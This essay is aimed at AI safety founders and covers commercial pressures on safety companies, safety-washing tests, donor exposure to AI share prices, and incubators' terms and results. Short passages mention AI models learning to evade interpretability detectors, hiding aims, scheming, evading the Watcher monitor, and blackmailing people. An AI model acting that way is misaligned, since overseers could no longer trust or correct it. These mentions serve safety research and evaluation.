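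Goodfire raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, according to Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*. For those investors to triple their money, the company would have to be worth at least $3.75 billion. Its partners include the Mayo Clinic and Microsoft. The company is putting more effort into shaping how models train, and people disagree about whether this helps safety.

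Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* explains the method with a model that learns arithmetic from text written in pirate slang. Goodfire's tools break each training update into labeled parts, so a developer can keep the arithmetic and discard the slang. The same approach might one day remove dishonesty. But many researchers hope to use interpretability as an independent check on a finished model, and a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it.

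Goodfire calls this "a real tension" and suggests using some techniques for training and different ones for testing. In one experiment, it used a detector to reward a model for avoiding false statements, and the detector could still spot them after billions of tokens of training. That is encouraging, but mistakes are easier to detect than aims a model deliberately hides. Nobody has shown that customers pushed Goodfire in this direction. Its leaders present this work as part of the company's purpose, and outsiders disagree about how much it matters to sales.

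Apollo made the most explicit attempt to protect its mission. It reserved the third seat on its board, and the sixth if the board grows that far, for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The first such director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Apollo announced no veto for him, so the other two directors could outvote him.

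Four months after the conversion, Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* described Watcher, a product that monitors coding agents and can block their actions. Apollo had also made evaluations its second priority, behind research into how scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims) might arise in future systems, because it said tests of today's models cannot predict the next generation. This looks like a move towards basic research, and there is no sign yet that Apollo is being pulled towards capabilities. But four months is a short time to judge by, and grants still support Apollo's governance work and some of its research.

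Mechanize sells RL environments to leading AI developers. Several of its founders came from Epoch AI, which had received money from donors concerned about AI safety, and some people in the field called its creation a betrayal. Matthew Barnett, a founder, replied that the company was separately funded and did not plan to make meaningful use of his earlier work. For years he had argued publicly against slowing AI. Mechanize is poor evidence that customers corrupt safety companies, because it was not founded as a safety company. But it shows that funding safety-adjacent research can train people who go on to speed up AI.

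### Will new founders sell RL environments?

Habryka predicted that encouraging young people to found AI safety organizations would by default produce companies selling "vaguely safety-adjacent" RL environments. He guessed that these companies mostly make things worse, but was not confident. In the comments on *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd replied that he knew of only two such startups with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organizations that promote safety. Kidd advises Halcyon Futures, which helped launch several of the organizations he praised, and Habryka's nonprofit depends on donations.

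Two out of 152 is about 1.3%, but counting organizations doesn't measure their size or influence. Habryka also replied that RL environments had only just become very profitable, and offered to bet that many more such companies would appear within one to two years.

The market has grown since that exchange in November 2025. Distill Intelligence's *Latest Mechanize News & Updates* lists a $9.1 million investment in Mechanize in April 2026, at a $500 million valuation, so the new investors bought less than 2% of the company. Fortune (2026) reported that Deeptune, which simulates office work for AI agents, had raised $43 million. Stephanie Palazzolo of The Information reported that another seller, Fleet, was discussing an investment at a valuation of about $750 million.

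None of this settles the bet, because Habryka's prediction concerned founders who come from AI safety, and nobody seems to have repeated Kidd's count. The upper end of Habryka's window is late 2027. For now, he appears right that the temptation is growing, but the claim that most new safety founders will give in to it has little support.

### A test for safety-washing

Safety-washing means presenting work as AI safety when it mainly improves AI capabilities, sales or reputation. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined each model's scores on capability tests into one number, then measured how closely scores on each safety benchmark tracked it. Several popular safety benchmarks tracked it closely, so a developer could report progress on safety simply by building a more capable model.

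A similar check can help a founder or funder judge a product:

1. Name the catastrophic failure that the product should make less likely, and a measurement that would show it working.
2. Find out whether that measurement improves anyway when models become more capable.
3. Ask why customers buy the product, and whether they would still buy it if it did nothing about that failure.
4. Look at the last time a customer wanted something more profitable and less relevant to safety, and what the company did.

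A customer might buy Watcher only to stop agents leaking passwords. Apollo could stage attempts by an agent to evade oversight and record how many each version of Watcher catches. If Watcher got better at finding leaked passwords but not at catching those attempts, its sales would be weak evidence that it reduces catastrophic risk. A product with a bad answer to the third question may still be worthwhile, since a tool can serve both purposes, but the company needs evidence other than revenue.

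### Grants and the price of AI shares

Donors have interests too, since much of the new philanthropy that AI safety groups hope for would come from shares in AI companies. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI listed their shares. Stan argues that money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

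Anthropic listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) cites an estimate that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its matching gifts were worth $156 billion at a price of $95. By 23 November the price had fallen to $87.64 and the total to about $144 billion, a drop of roughly $1.6 billion for each dollar off the share price. Anthropic's board may also give the fund another 2% of the company for every 50% rise in its value.

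The seven founders have separately pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, but they can revoke those pledges. Most employees must wait up to 180 days before selling shares, and the founders up to a year. Nobody knows how much of this money will reach AI safety. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) describes how charities that work on global poverty and animal welfare are preparing for the same money.

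A group that publishes a damaging finding about Anthropic could therefore reduce its own donors' ability to give. There is no public evidence that such donors have punished a critic, and many may give because they want criticism. Existing grants are also less exposed than Stan's argument might suggest. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funds Coefficient Giving with his wife, Cari Tuna. They also invested early in Anthropic, but moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally.

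A founder who plans to scrutinize AI companies can ask for a multi-year grant fixed in dollars, which protects the budget if the donor's AI shares lose value. The agreement should also let the group publish its findings without the donor's approval. Neither term guarantees renewal, so the group would still be safer with a second donor whose wealth doesn't come from AI.

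## Choosing an incubator and judging its results

Incubators and accelerators differ mainly in how much a founder must have decided before applying. Catalyze Impact, a nonprofit incubator, accepts people without a co-founder or a plan of their own. Seldon Lab, an accelerator in San Francisco, invests in young AI safety and security companies. Def/acc, short for "defensive acceleration," was a 2024 program at Entrepreneurs First (EF), an investor that pays individuals to look for a co-founder and an idea. Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, wants founders who already know what they are building.

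| | Catalyze Impact | Seldon Lab | Def/acc (2024) | Constellation Founders Residency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage | With or without a co-founder or plan | Very young companies | Individuals, plus a few existing teams | Founders with a tested plan |
| Length | About 3 months in the pilot; now varies | 12 weeks | 12 weeks, then 12 more if EF invests | 6 months |
| Place | Online, then London, in the pilot | San Francisco | London, with an optional second half in San Francisco | Berkeley |
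| Money | Stipend and introductions to funders | Investment, amount not advertised | Stipend, then $250,000 if EF invests | Introductions to funders only |
| Equity taken | None advertised | Yes, terms not advertised | 8%, plus a SAFE | None |
| Nonprofits | Yes | No | No | Yes |

### Catalyze Impact and its first eleven organizations

In 2023, Catalyze Impact proposed a three-month program for 20 people at a cost of $635,000. It raised only about $130,000 at first and adjusted the plan. More than 200 people applied for the pilot in the winter of 2024/25. Catalyze Impact's *AI Safety Incubation Program Applications Open* invited researchers, people with experience in operations or business, and people who could do some of both. Participants spent the first phase online, working on joint projects to find out whether they would make good co-founders. Those who wanted to continue and whom Catalyze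 judged a good fit then worked together in London with help from mentors and met possible funders.

Matching co-founders seems to have been hard. When Catalyze Impact introduced the eleven organizations from the pilot, seven listed only one founder. Catalyze had hoped that three in five participants would find a co-founder and still be working with that person four months after the program. It does not seem to have published how many did.

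Money was easier to find, at least in small amounts. Catalyze Impact runs a circle of donors who give new nonprofits around $50,000 to $300,000 each, and a separate network of investors for companies. Luthien, which builds software to control untrusted AI systems, soon received nearly $190,000 through the circle. Wiser Human, which tests safeguards on AI agents, received $15,000 towards the $400,000 it wanted. Six of the ten organizations that named a target wanted more than $300,000, so a founder will probably need another funder soon after the program.

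By late 2026, the known results were mixed. Two of the eleven, Lyra Research and a company that had not yet announced its name, merged to form Ronak Mehta's Coordinal Research, which is now dormant. Luthien joined Seldon's second batch. Its founder, Dhyani, has since started another project, Separatrix, and writes about his work on Luthien in the past tense. He had a co-founder by then, so this does not show that Luthien closed.

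Wiser Human studied how to steer AI models towards reporting a problem instead of, for example, blackmailing someone. According to its *Develop technical framework for human control mechanisms for agentic AI systems*, it finished the work and posted a paper on how to design reporting channels for AI agents. Cecilia Callas, who had planned a fellowship for employees of leading AI companies, later reported seed funding for a communications project.

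Public updates on the other six are harder to find. Their plans ranged from legal protection for whistleblowers to recording mouse brains as a step towards emulating a whole brain. TamperSec, which makes enclosures that protect AI chips from physical tampering, was hiring engineers soon after the program. It had hoped to bring a product to market in 2025.

In September 2025, Catalyze Impact announced that it would run several programs a year from 2026. A March 2026 copy of its website, stored as Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, instead describes individual support and a stipend for each founder. By then Catalyze had incubated about 15 organizations, only four or so more than in the pilot, and it does not appear to have publicly introduced a second cohort. The individual format probably suits someone who is serious about founding an organization but has not settled on a problem. Someone who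 mainly wants to meet many possible co-founders should ask whether Catalyze still offers that.

### Seldon Lab and its customers

Seldon Labs, the public benefit corporation behind the accelerator, buys a stake in each company when the program starts. Its staff then help founders choose a problem, find a first customer and raise more money. *Founder Toolkit*, a directory of resources for AI safety founders, lists the accelerator as a program for pre-seed companies, which have not yet had a substantial investment.

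The first batch included Andon Labs, Workshop Labs and Lucid Computing, the company that verifies where AI models run. Andon Labs tests AI agents by letting them run small businesses, including a shop in Anthropic's office. Workshop Labs builds personal AI models for individuals. Together, the companies in the batch raised more than $10 million, and some won contracts with Anthropic and xAI, which shows that AI developers will pay for such work.

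The second batch ran from January to April 2026. Seldon planned for five to ten teams, and six presented to investors at the demo day on 16 April. Seldon Lab advertised automated cyber defense for critical infrastructure, new methods of AI control, and monitoring that it said outperformed Anthropic's Opus model at 1% of the cost. The natural buyers are infrastructure operators and businesses that use AI agents, but Seldon named no customers for this batch. Four of the teams were 0labs, WeaveMind, Gutenberg and Luthien. In Luthien's *Theory of Change* (2026), a co-founder says the aim is to turn research on AI control into software that companies can use. Dhyani calls the software free and open source, so Luthien would have to earn money from something else.

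Seldon's founders, Finn Metz and Esben Kran, acknowledge that some companies may drift away from the most important safety problems despite their guidance. Mehta saw pressure to do so at another accelerator, apparently the 5050 program run by the investment firm Fifty Years. In his account of Coordinal Research, he writes that everyone in the program's AI safety stream learned that investors mostly wanted security middleware, which is software that sits between a business and the AI models it uses. Founders who wanted strong funding had to give up much of their safety vision, and the others had to live on grants until they had a product customers wanted.

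Mehta had failed to raise enough money, which may have influenced his view. But Seldon advertised three kinds of product for its second batch, and two of them, cyber defense and monitoring, are close to what he describes. Seldon best suits a team that would want to build such a product anyway.

### Def/acc and the cost of a SAFE

Matt Clifford, a co-founder of EF, helped the UK government organize the 2023 AI Safety Summit. In *Introducing def/acc at EF* (2024), he wrote that society could respond to a dangerous technology by restricting it or by building better defenses, and that he wanted to fund the defenses. His list went well beyond AI and included detecting pandemics, stopping cyberattacks and helping people agree on facts despite widespread false information. He called better defensive technology "close to a free lunch," which seems too generous, since software that finds security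 flaws can help attackers as well as defenders.

The cohort met in London from September 2024. EF paid participants' living expenses for 12 weeks in return for an option to invest in whatever they started. Microsoft offered the startups up to $350,000 in cloud computing credits.

The cohort's results are hard to judge. Prince and Josh, two interns who later ran an AI security hackathon at Entrepreneurs First (EF), credit it with creating companies that build defensive technology, but do not name the companies. TamperSec is one participant with a clear link to AI safety. Def/acc does not seem to have run again. Clifford, who now works at Anthropic and is EF's non-executive chair, describes it as a program he ran in 2024. EF currently recruits people who want to build a company in any field in the United States.

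EF's terms are still a useful example of what founders give up for an investor's money. It paid $125,000 for 8% of a company, which values the company at about $1.56 million ($125,000 ÷ 0.08). It put in another $125,000 through a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), which turns into shares when the company next sells shares at an agreed price. Most SAFEs have a cap on the company value used to calculate how many shares the investor gets.

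EF's SAFE had no cap of its own, but it was a "most favored nation" SAFE, so EF could adopt any better terms the founders gave a later SAFE investor. Suppose the founders later raise $500,000 on a SAFE with a $5 million cap. The cap is post-money, so the $5 million includes the shares that all the SAFEs will become, but not the money from the next round. The new investor gets $500,000 ÷ $5 million, or 10%. EF adopts the same cap and gets $125,000 ÷ $5 million, or 2.5%.

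Now suppose that the next investors value the company above the cap and buy 20% of it. Leaving aside any shares for staff, ownership changes like this:

| | After EF's first $125,000 | After the SAFEs convert | After the next round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | 92% | 80.5% | 64.4% |
| EF, from its first purchase | 8% | 7% | 5.6% |
| EF, from its SAFE | – | 2.5% | 2% |
| Other SAFE investor | – | 10% | 8% |
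| New investors | – | – | 20% |

Two equal co-founders would each own about 32% at this point. If the next investors valued the company below the cap, the SAFE holders would own more than the table shows and the founders would own less.

Founders can keep most of the votes in a company even when they own a minority of its shares. Luthien gave its founders a class of shares with seven times the usual voting rights, to protect its mission through the early funding rounds. Under that arrangement, founders who owned 30% of a company would cast 75% of the votes.

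A SAFE is also less risky for founders than a loan, because they do not normally have to repay the money if the company fails. Mehta's investor used the same type of SAFE, which remains in force and would apply again if Mehta revived the company. But a founder who gets a similar sum from Project Tailwind keeps all the shares.

### Constellation and shorter programs

The Constellation Incubator lasted four months, admitted founders throughout the year and welcomed people who were still looking for an idea. Constellation has replaced it with the Founders Residency, which will take three to six teams from 11 January to 2 July 2027 and expects them to have tested their plan with people who know the field. Constellation argues that people exploring ideas already have plenty of support, and that founders struggle more with the next step, when they have a plan but lack staff and contacts.

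The residency has no curriculum. Teams get desks in a building that houses more than 25 AI safety organizations, introductions to funders and possible employees, and regular meetings with a staff member. Up to four people from each organization can work there, and they must come in at least three days a week. Constellation does not provide money, fiscal sponsorship or administrative help. It expects most teams to arrive with funding, but it will introduce those without any to funders who make grants of $250,000 or more. Teams can take part in Project Tailwind at the same time.

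This is a good offer for a funded team that needs to hire people in Berkeley. It would help a project based in Brussels or Washington much less, because the people its founder needs to meet work outside Berkeley. Applications for January have closed.

People who are not ready for six months in Berkeley have shorter options. Constellation's three-month Generator Residency is for individual generalists who want to build a project for the AI safety community, and does not require them to found an organization. Halcyon Futures combines a nonprofit with a venture fund, so it can help start projects and offer either grants or investment. BlueDot Impact's Incubator Week lets people try working with a friend or colleague for five days in San Francisco, with up to $200,000 in grants available. BlueDot has not announced the next round.

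A new two-week program for finding co-founders began in San Francisco in December 2026, with 30 participants. As keesbrinkmans explained in *Setting up an AI Safety program in 5 days, from scratch* (2026), the organizers heard about their funding only about a week before the start. They advertised widely and got five sign-ups in two days, three of them spam. Emails to selected people worked far better, and the organizers turned away some strong applicants. At least in San Francisco, there seem to be capable people who would consider founding something if someone asked them directly. It is not yet clear whether they will go on to do it.

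### Judging an incubator's claims

Incubators usually advertise how much money their companies raised. This number is easy to check, but it includes money the companies would have raised without the incubator. When Seldon sought funding for its second batch on Manifund, a website where people fund projects in public, Charbel-Raphael Segerie asked about the counterfactual impact of the first.

Kran replied that Seldon was responsible for at least $565,000 of direct investment that the companies would not otherwise have received. That is less than 6% of the $10 million total. He also said that Seldon had been decisive in Workshop Labs' funding round, and that Workshop Labs had independently reported this. If he did not count that whole round in the $565,000, Seldon's share of the total is larger.

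Kran thought Seldon's biggest contribution was keeping out a predatory investor, who he thought might have had a 40% chance of destroying a company's mission within two years. He said Seldon also helped with hiring, product decisions and becoming public benefit corporations. Blocking a bad investor could well be worth more than $565,000, but nobody can check the 40% estimate, because the investor never got in. He admitted that Seldon had less influence over the companies' strategy, since their founders had strong opinions. His answer is more informative than those most programs give, but he was asking for money when he gave it.

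Participants in Catalyze Impact's pilot estimated that it had sped up their work as founders by about 11 months on average. At the end of the online phase, 66% said the time had been at least three times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. At the end of the London phase, 85% said so. The London phase may have been better, but people who were getting little from the program were also less likely to continue to London, and their departure alone would raise the percentage.

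Mehta said he could not imagine Coordinal existing without Catalyze. He may be right, but a program can be the reason an organization exists and still have little effect on AI safety.

Several programs can also claim the same organization. TamperSec had support from Catalyze, def/acc, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Impact Academy, a training organization. Luthien went through both Catalyze and Seldon. A funder who adds up the programs' results would count each of these organizations more than once.

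The largest problem in judging an incubator's results is selection. An incubator tries to admit the teams most likely to succeed, so they should do better than the teams it rejects even if the program is useless. Suppose that 200 teams apply and the incubator admits the best 20. Half of the admitted teams go on to raise $1 million, compared with 10% of the rejected teams. If 40% of the admitted teams would have raised that much without the program, it increased their success rate by 10 percentage points, even though the gap between admitted and rejected teams is 40 points.

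A fairer test would compare the few teams that barely got in with the few that barely missed. The selectors judged those teams almost equally promising, so a large difference in their later achievements would more likely come from the program. A lottery among borderline applicants would be better still, because only chance would decide which of them got in.

Either test needs far more teams than these programs have. If admission raised a team's chance of success from 35% to 50%, a very large effect, researchers would need about 170 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Catalyze has incubated about 15 organizations. Several programs would have to combine their records over many years, and some rejected teams would join a different program, making the effect of admission look smaller.

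Incubators could still learn something by following up with the applicants they narrowly rejected. The program probably matters less than its founders believe if most of these applicants started the same organization anyway and found funding within a few months, but it may matter a lot if most gave up and took ordinary jobs. No AI safety incubator seems to have published such a comparison, although Catalyze alone rejected well over 100 people for its pilot.

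Fundraising is also a poor measure of success for a program that aims to reduce risk. In 2023, Catalyze set a target that at least 30% of its organizations would each raise more than $1 million within a year. By March 2026 it reported that most had raised "6 or 7 figures," which could mean as little as $100,000. It had also hoped for at least four papers at leading machine learning conferences within two years. Publishing papers is closer to a research group's purpose than raising money is, but reviewers at those conferences do not judge whether the work makes AI safer. A funder could learn more by paying a few experts to assess each organization's work without telling them which program, if any, its founders had attended.

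Kidd thinks that extra support rarely hurts founders, and he is probably right about free programs that pay a stipend. But joining a program can still mean spending six months, moving to California or giving up a tenth of the company. Before accepting, a founder should ask for a list of every team the program has admitted, including those that closed, and talk to some of the founders who do not appear on its website.
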